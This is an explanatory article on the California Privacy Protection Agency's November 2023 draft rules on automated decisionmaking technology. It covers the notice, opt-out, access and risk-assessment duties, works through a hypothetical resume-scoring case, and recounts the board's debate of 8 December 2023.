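# California's November 2023 draft rules on automated decisionmaking

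## The law behind the draft and the uses it covered

On 27 November 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) released draft rules for businesses that use computer tools to process personal information and make decisions about people, or to help a human make them. A business would have had to give notice before using such a tool, let people opt out of it, and explain the result to those who asked. The draft was for discussion at a board meeting on 8 December 2023 and had no legal force. Binding rules came later, and their duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

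### The mandate from the voters

The draft rested on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gives Californians rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them. In 2020 the state's voters approved a ballot measure, the California Privacy Rights Act. The measure amended the CCPA, created the agency, and required it to write rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *CPPA Solicits Comments on Cyber Audits, Risk Assessment, and AI Tech* (2023). In these risk assessments, a business weighs the benefits of a use of personal information against its risks to consumers and documents the analysis.

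A five-member board governs the agency. In December 2023 its members were Jennifer Urban (chair), Lydia de la Torre, Vinhcent Le, Jeffrey Worthe and Alastair Mactaggart, who had campaigned for the 2020 measure.

The mandate on ADMT is a single clause, then section 1798.185(a)(16) of the Civil Code, which staff reprinted at the head of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023). It directs the agency to issue rules "governing access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of ADMT, "including profiling". When a person asks for access, the business must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely outcome for that person. The clause lists no covered uses or exceptions. The statute defines profiling but not ADMT, as the National Law Review pointed out. The agency therefore had to settle almost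 everything that would determine the new rights' practical effect.

The CCPA applies to companies that do business in California and either have revenue above $25 million or deal heavily in personal information. It does not cover government bodies or nonprofits. It protects employees, independent contractors and job applicants as well as customers, which makes it "an outlier among US state privacy laws," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Regulator Previews Intentions for Cybersecurity, Privacy, and Automated Decisionmaking Regulations* (2023).

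Nobody had a good count of the businesses affected. The closest estimate is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) for 8 December, where Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, gave an upper bound of 20,000 to 30,000 businesses with revenue of at least $25 million. He called the numbers very preliminary, and he was answering a question about cybersecurity audits, not automated decisionmaking. The range reflects revenue alone because the agency's economists had not found a reliable way to combine it with their separate estimates of how much personal information firms process.

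The range also covers only California. Ashkan Soltani, the executive director, explained that the economists were following an earlier model, which counted firms with headquarters or a physical presence in the state. Mactaggart added that the law itself applies to anyone doing business there. The range could therefore be too high or too low for the ADMT draft. It leaves out covered firms based elsewhere and smaller firms that qualify through their data, but it includes firms that might never have used ADMT for any of the purposes on the agency's list.

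### Two years of preparation

Le and de la Torre made up the New Rules Subcommittee, which worked on all three subjects with the agency's staff. In December 2023, Urban said the subcommittee had been working for two years, which puts its start in late 2021. The agency took preliminary public comments from 10 February to 27 March 2023 and received more than fifty, including one from Colorado's Department of Law. The agency's *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking* (2023) also lists comments from American Express, the California Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and Mozilla.

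The subcommittee first made its thinking public on 14 July 2023. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) for that day, de la Torre read out a definition of ADMT that hardly changed afterwards. She and Le recommended that three uses should trigger the opt-out and access rights: decisions about things like loans and jobs, the monitoring of workers and students, and the tracking of people in public places. They raised two more for discussion only, the use of data about children under 16 and the training of ADMT. The list did not yet include behavioral advertising, which shows people advertisements chosen by profiling their behavior and interests.

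Drafts on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments followed on 29 August, in time for a board meeting on 8 September, according to Hunton's *CPPA Issues Draft CPRA Regulations on Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit* (2023). The agency's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023) already defined ADMT in almost the same words as the November draft and listed similar uses. The November draft, which covered notice, opt-out and access, was the last of the set to appear.

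In its announcement, *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), the agency credited the subcommittee with writing the draft rules. But De la Torre told the board on 8 December that they were "a staff draft", not yet a subcommittee one, brought forward to save time. That made them the least settled of the three texts before the board that day.

### What an informal draft is

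Every page of the draft carried a note that the agency had "not yet started the formal rulemaking process" and that the text was there to help the board and the public discuss it. A business that ignored it would have broken no rule. Formal rulemaking is the procedure that turns such a text into law, and Mondaq's *Proposed California Regulations for Automated Decision Making* sets out the order of steps:

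- The board votes to move to formal rulemaking.
- Staff prepare the draft and an economic analysis.
- The board issues the draft and opens a public comment period.
- The board adopts the rule or changes it in response to the comments.

As a further safeguard, Laird said, the package would return to the board for approval before the comment period opened. In November the agency expected to begin the formal process in 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft California AI Regulations Become One Step Closer to Reality* (2023) described further revision as likely before then. Staff seem to have written the draft with revision in mind, since they left several provisions as open options and repeatedly said they wanted public comment on the rest.

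### Broad definitions, limited uses

Staff defined ADMT as "any system, software, or process" that processes personal information and relies wholly or partly on computation to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking". They listed machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence only as examples of what such a system might be derived from.

Most of the breadth comes from the word "facilitate". A tool does not have to make the decision itself, so a credit score that a loan officer reads before making her own decision would be enough. The tool does not have to be AI either. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the July wording would cover many systems that do not rely on AI, and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by test score seems to qualify.

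Le said in July that staff had based the definition on several existing ones, including those in proposed state civil rights rules on employment and the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He thought no definition would satisfy every stakeholder.

ADMT also included profiling, and here the agency had little freedom, because it was working with the statute's own definition. Profiling is any automated processing of personal information "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyze or predict their:

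- performance at work, economic situation or health
- personal preferences, interests or reliability
- behavior, location or movements

The draft's third important term was a "decision that produces legal or similarly significant effects", or significant decision for short. It covered decisions that provide or deny someone housing, healthcare, education, insurance, loans or other financial services, jobs, contracts, pay, or essential goods and services, or that result in access to any of these. Decisions about criminal justice counted too. Because the definition included provision as well as denial, an applicant who got a loan would have had the same opt-out and access rights as one who was refused.

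Staff expected the list of covered uses, rather than the definitions, to limit the rules' scope. Kristen Anderson, an agency attorney, told the board that the draft did "not regulate all uses of ADMT". Her colleague Neelofer Shaikh, discussing the companion draft on risk assessments, explained that a company is covered only if it is a business under the statute and uses ADMT in one of the listed ways. A shop's accounting software could therefore meet the definition of ADMT without creating any duties for the shop.

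The list of covered uses narrows the definition a good deal where a use is tied to an outcome, such as the refusal of a mortgage, but much less where a use is tied only to profiling. Almost any automated analysis of a person's behavior or whereabouts counts as profiling. Some board members objected on roughly this ground in December.

### The six uses

The list had six entries. Staff put three forward as proposals and marked the other three as options for the board to discuss.

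The agency's examples of **significant decisions** were decisions about employment and pay. The September draft on risk assessments gives a fuller example, in which a rideshare company uses ADMT to allocate rides and set fares and bonuses for its drivers. This counted as a significant decision because it affects contracting opportunities and compensation. Anderson said this category had the most significant impact on people's lives.

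**Profiling of workers, applicants and students.** This entry covered profiling even if no decision followed from it. The draft's examples for employees included keystroke loggers, productivity and attention monitors, video recording, facial recognition, automated emotion assessment, location and speed trackers, and tools that monitor web browsing or social media. The draft used the statute's term, "profiling", where the subcommittee had spoken in July of technology used to "monitor or surveil" these groups. Shaikh's reason for including the entry was that people cannot leave a workplace as easily as a website.

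**Profiling in public places.** The draft defined a public place broadly, as anywhere that is open to or serves the public, including shops, restaurants, stadiums, hospitals, medical offices, transit, streets and parks. The technologies it listed included Wi-Fi and Bluetooth tracking, drones, facial recognition, geofencing (detecting when a device enters a set area) and license-plate recognition. One of the September examples was a grocery chain that tracks customers' phones over Wi-Fi to see how they move around its stores. As with workers, the draft covered this profiling even if the business made no decision about the person.

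**Behavioral advertising.** The subcommittee added this use itself. The CCPA already had a term, "cross-context" behavioral advertising, for advertising based on what people do across different companies' sites and services. Anderson told the board that the new opt-out would go further, so it would also have covered a business that profiles customers from their activity on its own site. A business would have needed opt-in consent to profile consumers it knew to be under 16 for advertising, from a parent for children under 13 and from the young person for those aged 13 to 15. The agency's public announcement listed behavioral advertising alongside the three firm proposals, without mentioning that it was still an option.

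One option in the draft would have extended the opt-out right to profiling of under-16s for any purpose, but only where the business had "actual knowledge" of the person's age.

**Training ADMT.** The last option covered using personal information to build a tool rather than to judge the person it came from. The September draft gave the example of a technology company that extracts faceprints from people's photographs to train its facial-recognition system. De la Torre had said in July that this use and the one involving people under 16 were newer ideas that might have no match in other states' or countries' frameworks.

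Training fits poorly with the rest of the draft because the access right was largely a right to learn what a tool had concluded about you, and a system may never have been used on a person whose photograph helped train it. Anderson told the board that staff would have to rework the language if it wanted either of the last two options. Staff still recommended keeping all six entries for now so that the public could comment on them.

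The subcommittee also offered another way to arrange the list. The agency's *Addendum to Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023), a two-page template, gives each use its own named right, such as a right to opt out of "intrusive surveillance" or of the use of personal information to train artificial intelligence. Consumers might understand these rights more easily than a right to opt out of "automated decisionmaking technology", though the template left most of the details blank.

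### How this compared with Europe and Colorado

In their slides for the meeting, *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023), agency staff cited Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Rule 9 under the Colorado Privacy Act as reference points. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Colorado gives people a right to opt out of profiling used in decisions with such effects.

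Anderson said that staff had tried to harmonize with other laws where the CCPA allowed it, but that the California mandate was not limited to fully automated processing or to profiling that leads to a significant decision. The draft could therefore cover a score that merely helps a manager, or a camera system that analyzes shoppers without deciding anything about them.

She also pointed to the CCPA's coverage of employees, contractors and job applicants. This coverage distinguishes the CCPA more from Colorado's act than from European data protection law, which also covers workers. De la Torre had told the July meeting that Colorado regulates employee data, but she seems to have misspoken, because Colorado's act excludes people acting as employees or job applicants.

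## What businesses would have had to do

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company advertises for a shift supervisor and receives 400 applications. It has bought software that scores each resume from 0 to 100 against the job description, and its recruiter reads only those that score 70 or more. The company rejects one applicant, Ana, who scores 62.

If a company large enough to be subject to the CCPA used software to score resumes, the draft rules would have covered that use on two grounds, because the software helps decide who gets a job and because it profiles job applicants. The company would have had to notify applicants before scoring their resumes, let them opt out, and give them an explanation if they asked for one. A companion draft would also have required the company to write a risk assessment before using the software on anyone.

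### The notice before use

Under section 7017 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft, a business would have had to put a "Pre-use Notice" where people would come across it before the software processed their information. For a company that recruits online, that would probably have been the application page.

The notice would have had to state a specific purpose. Staff ruled out generic phrases such as "to improve our services". A business could probably have written "to score resumes and decide whom to interview", but presumably not "to improve our hiring". The notice would also have had to describe the rights to opt out and to ask for information, and explain how to use them.

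More detail had to be available behind a link or in a second layer of the notice:

- the software's logic, including the key parameters that affect its output and why they are key
- the intended output (the draft's own example is "a numerical score of compatibility")
- how the business plans to use that output to make a decision, and what part any human plays
- whether the business's use of the software has had an evaluation for validity, reliability and fairness, and how it came out

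Section 7017 would not have required a business to evaluate its software. A business that had done no evaluation could have said so and still complied. The pressure to test came from the draft rules on risk assessments, which would have required a business to explain how it evaluates its software.

Shaikh told the board that there was "no exception to providing a pre-use notice", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. But a business that used automated decisionmaking technology for security, fraud prevention or safety could leave out details that would compromise that work.

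The text is less clear about what a business had to tell people if it did not have to offer an opt-out. One clause required the business to tell them that it did not have to offer one and to name the exception it was relying on. Another excused it from notifying them about the opt-out right. Staff probably meant that the business need not describe the right but should still tell people why they did not have it.

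### Opting out

Section 7030 would have required businesses to offer at least two ways to opt out, including one that matched how the business mainly dealt with people. A business that dealt with people online had to offer a form linked from the notice. The second method could be a phone number, an email address or a paper form. A cookie banner was not enough by itself, because cookies concern the collection of information and not necessarily its use in automated decisionmaking technology.

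Under the draft, opting out had to take few steps, and a business could not make people create an account to do it. The business could ask for proof of identity only if it had determined and documented that honoring a fraudulent request would more likely than not harm consumers. It could refuse a request it had good reason to believe was fraudulent, but it had to explain why. People could also appoint an agent to opt out for them.

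If Ana opted out before applying, the company could not have run her resume through the software. The draft did not specify an alternative or give her an express right to a human reviewer. Shaikh answered that the CCPA already forbids discrimination against people who use their privacy rights. For example, she said, an applicant who declines emotion-recognition software in an interview should not lose the job opportunity over it. To avoid penalizing Ana for opting out, the company would in practice have needed a person to read her resume.

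If she opted out only after the rejection, the company would have had to stop processing her information with the software as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days. It would also have had to pass her request on to its service providers and anyone else processing her information with the same software, and instruct them to comply in the same period. The company would have had to wait at least 12 months before asking her to consent again.

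A late opt-out would have done little for Ana's application, since nothing in section 7030 required the company to reconsider a decision it had already made. It might even have hurt her, because the company could "neither use nor retain" personal information that the software had already processed. Read literally, that includes her resume as well as her score. Ana would have done better to ask for her explanation first and opt out afterwards.

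### When a business could refuse an opt-out

A business would not have had to offer an opt-out if it used ADMT solely for one of four purposes and the use was necessary for that purpose. Three of the purposes were preventing and investigating security incidents, resisting fraud or other illegal acts against the business, and protecting people's lives and physical safety. The use would also have had to comply with section 7002 of the agency's existing rules, which allows businesses to use personal information only in ways people reasonably expect, for a compatible purpose, or with their consent.

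The fourth purpose was to provide a good or service that the consumer had "specifically requested". This exception could have negated much of the opt-out right, since most companies can describe their software as necessary to what they sell. Staff therefore added the condition that the business have "no reasonable alternative method of processing".

The draft presumed that an alternative existed if anyone in the same industry, or a similar one, was using or had ever used another method to provide something similar. A business could rebut the presumption by showing at least one of the following:

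1. **Futility.** The draft's example is a job-matching service that must screen thousands of resumes within a few hours to fill a same-day job.
2. **A worse result.** The alternative would produce a good or service that is "not as valid, reliable, and fair". Here the example is another screening method that is more likely than the software to have a disparate impact on protected groups, meaning that it disadvantages them disproportionately.
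3. **Extreme hardship.** The draft describes a business with $25 million in annual revenue and 20 employees, whose only alternative would cost several million dollars or require 50 new staff with specific technical expertise.

The presumption mattered less than its wording suggests, because the business had the burden of proof with or without it. Even if nobody in the industry had ever used an alternative, the business still had to demonstrate one of the same three things. It also had to document its reasoning and give that documentation to the agency within five business days of a request, so in practice it would have needed to prepare it before any request arrived.

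Ana's employer would have struggled on all three grounds. People read resumes by hand long before they had software for it, so the presumption would have applied. Reading 400 resumes at five minutes each would have taken about 33 hours, which is tedious but not futile. The hardship example describes a business at the CCPA's revenue threshold, and a larger one would presumably have had to show a much greater burden. Fairness would have been the employer's strongest ground, but it would have needed evidence that its recruiters treated protected groups worse than the software did.

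De la Torre read the exception as not covering job applicants at all, because they do not request a service. The draft contains some evidence against her reading. Its examples are about resume screening, and one subclause refers to providing a "good or opportunity", although the exception itself mentions only goods and services. But the examples describe firms whose business is matching people to jobs, so for an ordinary employer filling its own vacancy, her reading seems to fit the text better.

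### Advertising and children

None of the four exceptions applied to behavioral advertising. If the warehouse company had also profiled visitors to its careers site to show them advertisements, it would have had to let Ana opt out of that profiling. It could not have required her to prove her identity first, but it could have asked for the information it needed to find her records.

Under the draft's opt-in rule for people known to be under 16, a business would have had to tell whoever consented that they could opt out later. For a child under 13, it would also have needed a reasonable method of checking that the person consenting was the child's parent or guardian. This consent would have been in addition to any that federal children's privacy law required.

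The rule depended on a business having "actual knowledge" of a person's age, which gave businesses some reason not to find out. The alternative format in the California Privacy Protection Agency's addendum would have treated a business that "willfully disregards" someone's age as if it knew. It would also have required businesses to get an opt-in from people they knew were under 16 for profiling connected with each of the named rights, not just for advertising.

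### What a rejected applicant could learn

Under section 7031, a business that used automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision would have had to notify the person if the result was a denial, such as a refused job or lower pay. The notice would have had to say that the business had made a decision about them, that they could ask how it had used ADMT, how to ask, and that they could complain to the California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general. The law firm Wilson Sonsini described this as an affirmative obligation, meaning that the business had to give the notice even if nobody asked for it. The notice would not have had to include any score the technology produced or the reasons for the decision.

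For those, Ana had to make a request, and the company had to verify her identity before answering. Its reply had to be in plain language. With invented details, it might have told her that:

- the company used the software to decide which applicants to interview, and her score was 62
- it rejected everyone below 70, considered nothing else at that stage, and had no person read her resume
- the parameters that mattered most were years spent supervising staff and a forklift certificate, and the software found one year and no certificate
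- the software recognizes only certificates listed under their official names
- the vendor had tested the software for accuracy but not for fairness
- scores can range from 0 to 100

Most rejected applicants are told much less than this. The fourth item would count as one of the logic's "assumptions and limitations," which the reply had to cover. It could be the most useful item to Ana if she holds the certificate under another name. The reply also had to explain how she could complain to the company and use her other CCPA rights, including the right to correct personal information. Section 7031 did not require the company to score her again.

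The draft included the range of outputs so that people could see how they "stack up relative to others", as Shaikh put it. It suggested, but did not require, that a business give the five most common outputs of the previous calendar year and the share of consumers who received each. That works for a tool that sorts people into a few categories, but it would be nearly useless for a score out of 100, since the five most common scores might cover only a small share of applicants. Giving only the range "0 to 100" might have satisfied the rule, but Ana could not have told from it whether 62 was a typical score.

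The service exception did not limit this right. Even if the company had successfully argued that it could not hire without the software, it would still have had to give Ana her score and the explanation. A business could withhold information only when it used the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety, and only if disclosing that information would compromise that work.

### The risk assessment

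The notice, opt-out and explanation all depend on individuals reading and asking. The companion draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), would have put the burden on businesses. It came out on the same day as the ADMT draft, according to Byte Back's *CPPA Publishes Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology AI Regulations* (2023).

**What triggered one.** Section 7150 required an assessment before a business began any of the following:

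- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information, with an exemption for routine employment purposes such as payroll
- using ADMT for significant decisions, for behavioral advertising, or to profile workers, applicants, students or people in public places
- processing the personal information of anyone it knew to be under 16
- training certain kinds of ADMT or artificial intelligence on personal information (an option for the board to discuss)

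The training option covered systems that might identify people from biometric data, detect faces, speech or emotions, generate deepfakes, or operate as generative models such as large language models. It also covered tools for any of the ADMT uses in the list. A marked-up copy from the California Privacy Protection Agency shows that the new text made behavioral advertising a separate trigger and limited the training option to these listed uses, whereas the September version had referred to training artificial intelligence in general.

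When weighing benefits against harms, the business would have had to describe the benefits specifically. For an employer, "saves our recruiter 30 hours per vacancy" would probably be specific enough, but "improves our hiring" would not. If the benefit was money from selling or sharing personal information, the business would have had to say so and, where possible, estimate the profit.

Section 7152 listed nine kinds of harm for businesses to consider where they applied, including discrimination, economic loss, psychological distress and the chilling of free speech. For resume scoring, the obvious ones are discrimination and lost job opportunities. The business would have had to state how large and how likely each harm was, explain how it had worked this out, and describe its safeguards. It would then have had to decide whether the harms that remained after those safeguards outweighed the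 benefits.

Section 7155 would have prohibited the processing if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The business would have weighed them itself, and the draft had no formula for comparing, say, saved hours with a higher error rate for older applicants. But the prohibition didn't depend on the business's own conclusion, so it seems the agency could have disagreed.

For automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), Ana's employer would also have had to explain why it used software instead of people, which metrics it used for validity, reliability and fairness, and what the results were. The draft suggested error rates across demographic groups as one way to report on fairness. If the employer had compared other products, it would also have had to explain why it preferred this one.

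The employer would have had to name who was responsible for the software, describe that person's qualifications to understand it, and state whether they had authority to influence how the company used its output. In the example, nobody looks at a resume that scores below 70, so the company would have had to justify the lack of human review and describe the safeguards that made up for it. It would also have had to explain why if it had not consulted outside parties, such as bias experts or consumer groups.

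A warehouse company that bought its software probably could not answer many of the risk assessment questions alone. Section 7154 therefore applied to any business that had trained such a system on personal information and made it available to others for a use that required an assessment. That business had to give the others "all facts necessary" for their own assessments. Under the training option, developers also had to explain the system's suitable uses and limits. A separate provision required service providers to cooperate with their customers' assessments. Shaikh told the board that the aim was to avoid leaving businesses "in the dark" about models they had not built. However, the section 7154 duty fell on "a business", so a small vendor below the CCPA's thresholds might have escaped it unless it was acting as a service provider.

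For processing already under way when the rules took effect, a business would have had a provisional 24 months to complete its assessment. It would then have had to review each assessment at least every three years, and update it whenever a material change reduced the benefits, increased the harms or weakened the safeguards. Staff left open whether automated decisionmaking technology should have a shorter review cycle.

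Section 7158, on submitting assessments to the agency, was an option for discussion. A business would have had to send its first set of materials within 24 months and another set every year. Each set would have contained an abridged version of every assessment and a certificate of compliance from the most senior executive responsible. The agency could have demanded the full versions at any time, and the business would have had five business days to respond.

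De la Torre, who has prepared similar assessments, told the board that the full versions can run to 40 or 80 pages. Soltani, the executive director, said the draft required so much detail partly because a foreign regulator that receives many assessments had told staff it almost always has to go back for more information. A business could choose to publish its full assessments, with trade secrets removed, and link to them from its submission or from the pre-use notice. Ana would have seen the company's own analysis of the software only if the company had published it.

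## The board debate of 8 December 2023

Objections to the ADMT draft began before staff had presented it. During the discussion of risk assessments, Mactaggart turned to the definition that both drafts shared, and the argument ran until a late lunch. Urban, Worthe and Mactaggart were discussing the ADMT text for the first time. One might have expected the draft's two sharpest critics to defend it. Mactaggart, whom the Daily Journal's *Board drafting privacy regulations argue over opt-outs* (2023) identified as a real estate developer, had campaigned for the ballot measure behind the rules, and de la Torre sat on the subcommittee that had prepared them.

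### How much software the rules would reach

Mactaggart said the definition of ADMT was "basically software". According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, he gave the example of a business that buys an accounting program to remind it when to pay its bills. The program helps someone make a decision, so he thought the business would have to write a risk assessment explaining why it hadn't bought a different program.

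Shaikh replied that only the listed uses counted, which answers the accounting example. Mactaggart also thought the list was too broad, and this objection was stronger. One listed use was profiling people in public places. Someone on the street who searches Yelp for a Chinese restaurant, opens a map app or orders an Uber is in a public place, and the app is analyzing their location or preferences.

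He preferred the wording of the European Union's data protection law, which refers to systematic monitoring of public areas on a large scale. Le said he might add "systematic". Shaikh said that staff had never meant to cover people who happen to use an app outdoors, and offered to redraft. Staff were concerned about technology like facial recognition and license-plate readers.

Nobody defended the wider reading, so this was mostly a drafting problem. But the word "systematic" might not have fixed it, because a map app also tracks its users systematically. Mactaggart seems to have been distinguishing people who choose a service from people who don't know that anyone is watching them.

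De la Torre asked whether a business that picks one contractor's bid from several would be making a significant decision about the losing bidders. Mactaggart asked the same about Uber assigning a ride, or DoorDash choosing one driver over another. Shaikh offered to clarify the word "opportunity", which she said meant decisions such as hiring, promoting or firing someone. That could have helped answer the question about bids, but it could not have settled the one about gig work, because the agency's own September example had treated the allocation of rides as a significant decision. Shaikh said later that many people in the gig economy work as contractors and should have similar protection.

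Urban had the opposite concern. The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" comes from European law, and she pointed out that the California statute contains no such limit. She worried that the phrase might work differently in California, because European law prohibits processing by default and gives people a right to contest decisions, whereas California law allows processing by default and lets people opt out or ask for information. Le said the phrase was mainly an easy name for the category. Urban did not ask for a change before the draft moved ahead.

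De la Torre suggested either narrowing the broad definition or keeping it and requiring less of businesses. Mactaggart said he was "somewhat indifferent" between the two options. Shaikh wanted to leave the definition largely intact until the businesses that use these tools had commented on it.

### Whether workers could refuse monitoring

Mactaggart wanted to remove the opt-out for workers entirely. He cited software that checks whether truck drivers have slept enough, whether pilots land on the right part of the runway, and whether bartenders are stealing. He saw no reason why a call center worker who takes two calls an hour, when the average is 27, should be able to opt out of having calls counted. He said the rule could cover even an entry badge if an employer used it to check attendance. He added that if the state extended the law to government bodies, police officers could refuse software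 that reviews their body-camera footage.

He did want employers to disclose monitoring. The Daily Journal opened its report with his remark that employees "should absolutely know that it is going on." He also opposed monitoring people outside work or on their own phones.

Shaikh cited the difficulty of leaving a job and said the exceptions would protect much of the monitoring that employers need. For example, an employer would not have to offer an opt-out when checking that staff were not getting around its computer access controls. The right to opt out was meant for other cases, such as a workplace wellness program that tracks employees' movements or a job interview that uses emotion recognition.

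Mactaggart did not think the exceptions were enough. His own example of the sleep check would probably have qualified under the safety exception, and his example of a bartender stealing under the one for fraud and illegal acts. But those exceptions applied only if the business used the tool solely for the exempt purpose, so a sleep monitor that also scored drivers on punctuality would not have qualified. The call-center software would probably not have qualified under any exception. On that example, he and the staff disagreed about whether an employee should be able to say no.

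Removing the entry might also have achieved less than he wanted. If the call counts helped decide someone's pay or dismissal, they could still have opted out under the separate entry on significant decisions. When Urban asked him about using the significant-decision test for workers, he said he liked it, provided staff dealt with the problem of gig contractors.

Urban used truck drivers as a counterexample, citing research by Karen Levy, a professor who has studied long-haul drivers under intense surveillance. She said the monitoring was not clearly well matched to safety, and that much of its purpose was to make drivers go faster and rest less. Mactaggart answered that he was still glad of an alarm that goes off when a driver has been on the road too long. Both points can be true, since an employer can use the same tracking data to make drivers stop or to make them hurry. Urban added that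 home and work had become harder to separate for many people since the pandemic, and said she could not decide the question without hearing from experts and the public.

Mactaggart proposed his own test: whether an employee would reasonably expect to be monitored in a given way. He thought it would rule out searching for staff with medical problems before a round of layoffs, or tracking union organizers when they visit colleagues at home after work. But the test has a flaw, because employees' expectations follow common practice. If most employers logged keystrokes and told their staff so, a reasonable employee would come to expect it.

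### A named right against "intrusive profiling"

De la Torre supported an opt-out for workers, but only from what she called intrusive surveillance or intrusive profiling. She also wanted people to have a right to human intervention, but not a right to opt out of technology as such. As a teacher, she can take attendance on paper or in her university's software, and attendance affects grades either way. She uses the software because it is quicker, and she saw no reason why her use of it should give a student a right to refuse.

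She asked Shaikh more than once for an example of profiling that was not intrusive but still deserved an opt-out. Shaikh asked what she meant by "intrusive" and read out the technologies listed in the draft. Urban suggested a school that tracks students to help those who are falling behind. Some people would welcome that and others would find it intrusive, which shows why the category might be useful but would be hard to define.

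The staff had written a broad right with broad exceptions. De la Torre wanted a narrower right with narrower exceptions, and she had several reasons:

- Under the staff's version, a business that used ordinary technology had to prove that it could deny an opt-out. She thought this reversed the burden of proof, because most technology is merely efficient.
- Broad exceptions leave businesses to decide how far the right extends. If the agency defined the right tightly at the start, it would keep that control.
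- People understand a right with a plain name. She thought the CCPA's right to opt out of the "sale" of personal information had succeeded partly for this reason.
- A company that had to offer customers an opt-out from "intrusive profiling" might give up the practice to avoid the label.

She also doubted that individual rights do much to make a system fair, and thought risk assessments would do more. The warehouse example supports her view. If Ana opts out, the software still scores the other 399 applicants the same way, and any bias in it remains.

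Shaikh replied that the statute defines neither "intrusive" nor "surveillance", and that California regulations must meet a standard of clarity. She said staff would have to define the words and would then face the same arguments about what they covered. If the board wanted this approach, staff would need clear direction from all five members. The California Privacy Protection Agency's addendum supports her point, since it never defines "intrusive surveillance" and contains no exceptions.

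Her answer does not settle de la Torre's point about the label, because an unflattering name could discourage companies from a practice even if its legal definition were as long as the staff's list. Mactaggart said he was fine with defining things this way, provided the definition was tied to reasonable expectations.

### The service exception and the duty to explain

Worthe and Mactaggart both criticized the exception for ADMT that is necessary to provide what a consumer asked for. Worthe thought it was too loose, saying "you could drive a lot of things through it", while Mactaggart thought businesses would have to do far too much work to use it.

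Staff answered Worthe by describing the safeguards in the text, including the presumption about alternatives. The transcript attributes this explanation to Urban, but the speaker was almost certainly Anderson, since Shaikh had just said that Anderson would take the question. Worthe seemed satisfied for the time being. He asked only that companies get more than five business days to hand over their reasoning. He said a letter might arrive while someone was away, and that ten days would make little difference to the agency.

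Mactaggart gave the example of a customer who orders a car and then opts out of the software that finds the driver. He argued that the company cannot send the car without the software, so it should not have to show that no alternative exists. He made the same argument about Amazon assigning a driver to a package. He thought the draft presumed that automated decisionmaking was bad, when it could be "a tool or a weapon". He wanted to require only that the software be necessary and that the business be able to show this if the agency asked.

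The Amazon example is weaker than it looks, because assigning a driver to a package is probably not a significant decision about the customer, so the customer would have had no opt-out anyway. The car is a better example if one accepts his reading of the rule on public places. His alternative was also closer to the draft than he made it sound, since the draft already required necessity. He wanted to remove the presumption and the set list of ways to rebut it. Shaikh said staff had been trying to find exactly this line. They wanted to stop companies from profiling people "just because it can" happen, and asked members for help with the wording.

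Worthe had also asked whether a business could turn away a customer who opted out. Shaikh cited the CCPA's ban on discrimination and said the exception was not meant to allow take-it-or-leave-it offers.

Mactaggart's last objection concerned the explanations owed to people who had been turned down. He asked whether an employer with 10,000 applicants for a job must write to 9,999 of them and then answer those who want to know why. He feared that companies would keep personal information they would otherwise delete, in case somebody asked. The worry is fair, because Ana's employer could not have told her how the software reached 62 unless it had kept some record of it. Mactaggart admitted that he had no good answer, because he also wanted to prevent discrimination in hiring. Urban called it a great question, but nobody tried to answer it that day.

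### Starting small or starting strict

Many of these disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what to do under uncertainty. Mactaggart, who described himself as a "less is more" person, argued that the agency should begin with fewer requirements because it could easily add more later. He especially objected to requiring businesses to assess harms such as discrimination and damage to constitutional rights. A court had recently ruled against another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, and he read the decision as a warning against making companies give their opinions about harm.

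Le replied that a business using software to control access to jobs or healthcare has to know whether the software works. He said that the draft's questions about validity, reliability and fairness were a tiny subset of what the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already recommends for AI systems. He mentioned an allegation that an algorithm had wrongly denied 90% of the Medicaid claims it handled. He added that the draft did not impose any one definition of fairness and that he was open to less burdensome ways of getting the same result.

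Urban agreed with Mactaggart that the agency can amend its rules but, unlike him, preferred to start with a protective rule and pull back if businesses showed that it was unworkable. She said companies were already building these systems, and it is easier to "bake privacy in than to bolt it on afterwards". Adding protections later, she argued, would cost businesses more and leave people unprotected in the meantime.

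Who was right depends on which mistake is easier to undo. Urban's argument is strong for system design, which is expensive to change once a system is in use, but weaker for paperwork, because a company cannot recover months spent on an unnecessary assessment. De la Torre made the related point that the risk assessment rules had no separate threshold for smaller companies, so a firm without a general counsel would face the same demands as a large one.

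Mactaggart gave some ground on one item. He had objected to asking companies how much they earn from selling personal information. Shaikh and Le explained that the statute requires weighing benefits against risks, which is hard to do without knowing the benefit. Mactaggart called this "well said" and moved on to the list of harms.

The members also settled some deadlines for risk assessments, mostly in businesses' favor. Le had suggested 12 months for the first round, but de la Torre, Worthe and Mactaggart preferred 24, which the board accepted. They favored a review every three years, and there was support for dropping the annual submission when nothing had changed.

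### What the members agreed on

Nobody argued against regulating ADMT in decisions about things like healthcare and loans. Board members also showed little resistance to the three uses that staff had marked only as options. Mactaggart called himself a "big, huge fan" of the opt-out from behavioral advertising, because the rule was clear and the companies were trying to track people. He also wanted to include the options on under-16s and on training, at least to get feedback, and Worthe was fine with all three. The most contentious uses, those involving workers and public places, were ones that staff had put forward as firm proposals.

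### Who wrote the draft, and who would revise it

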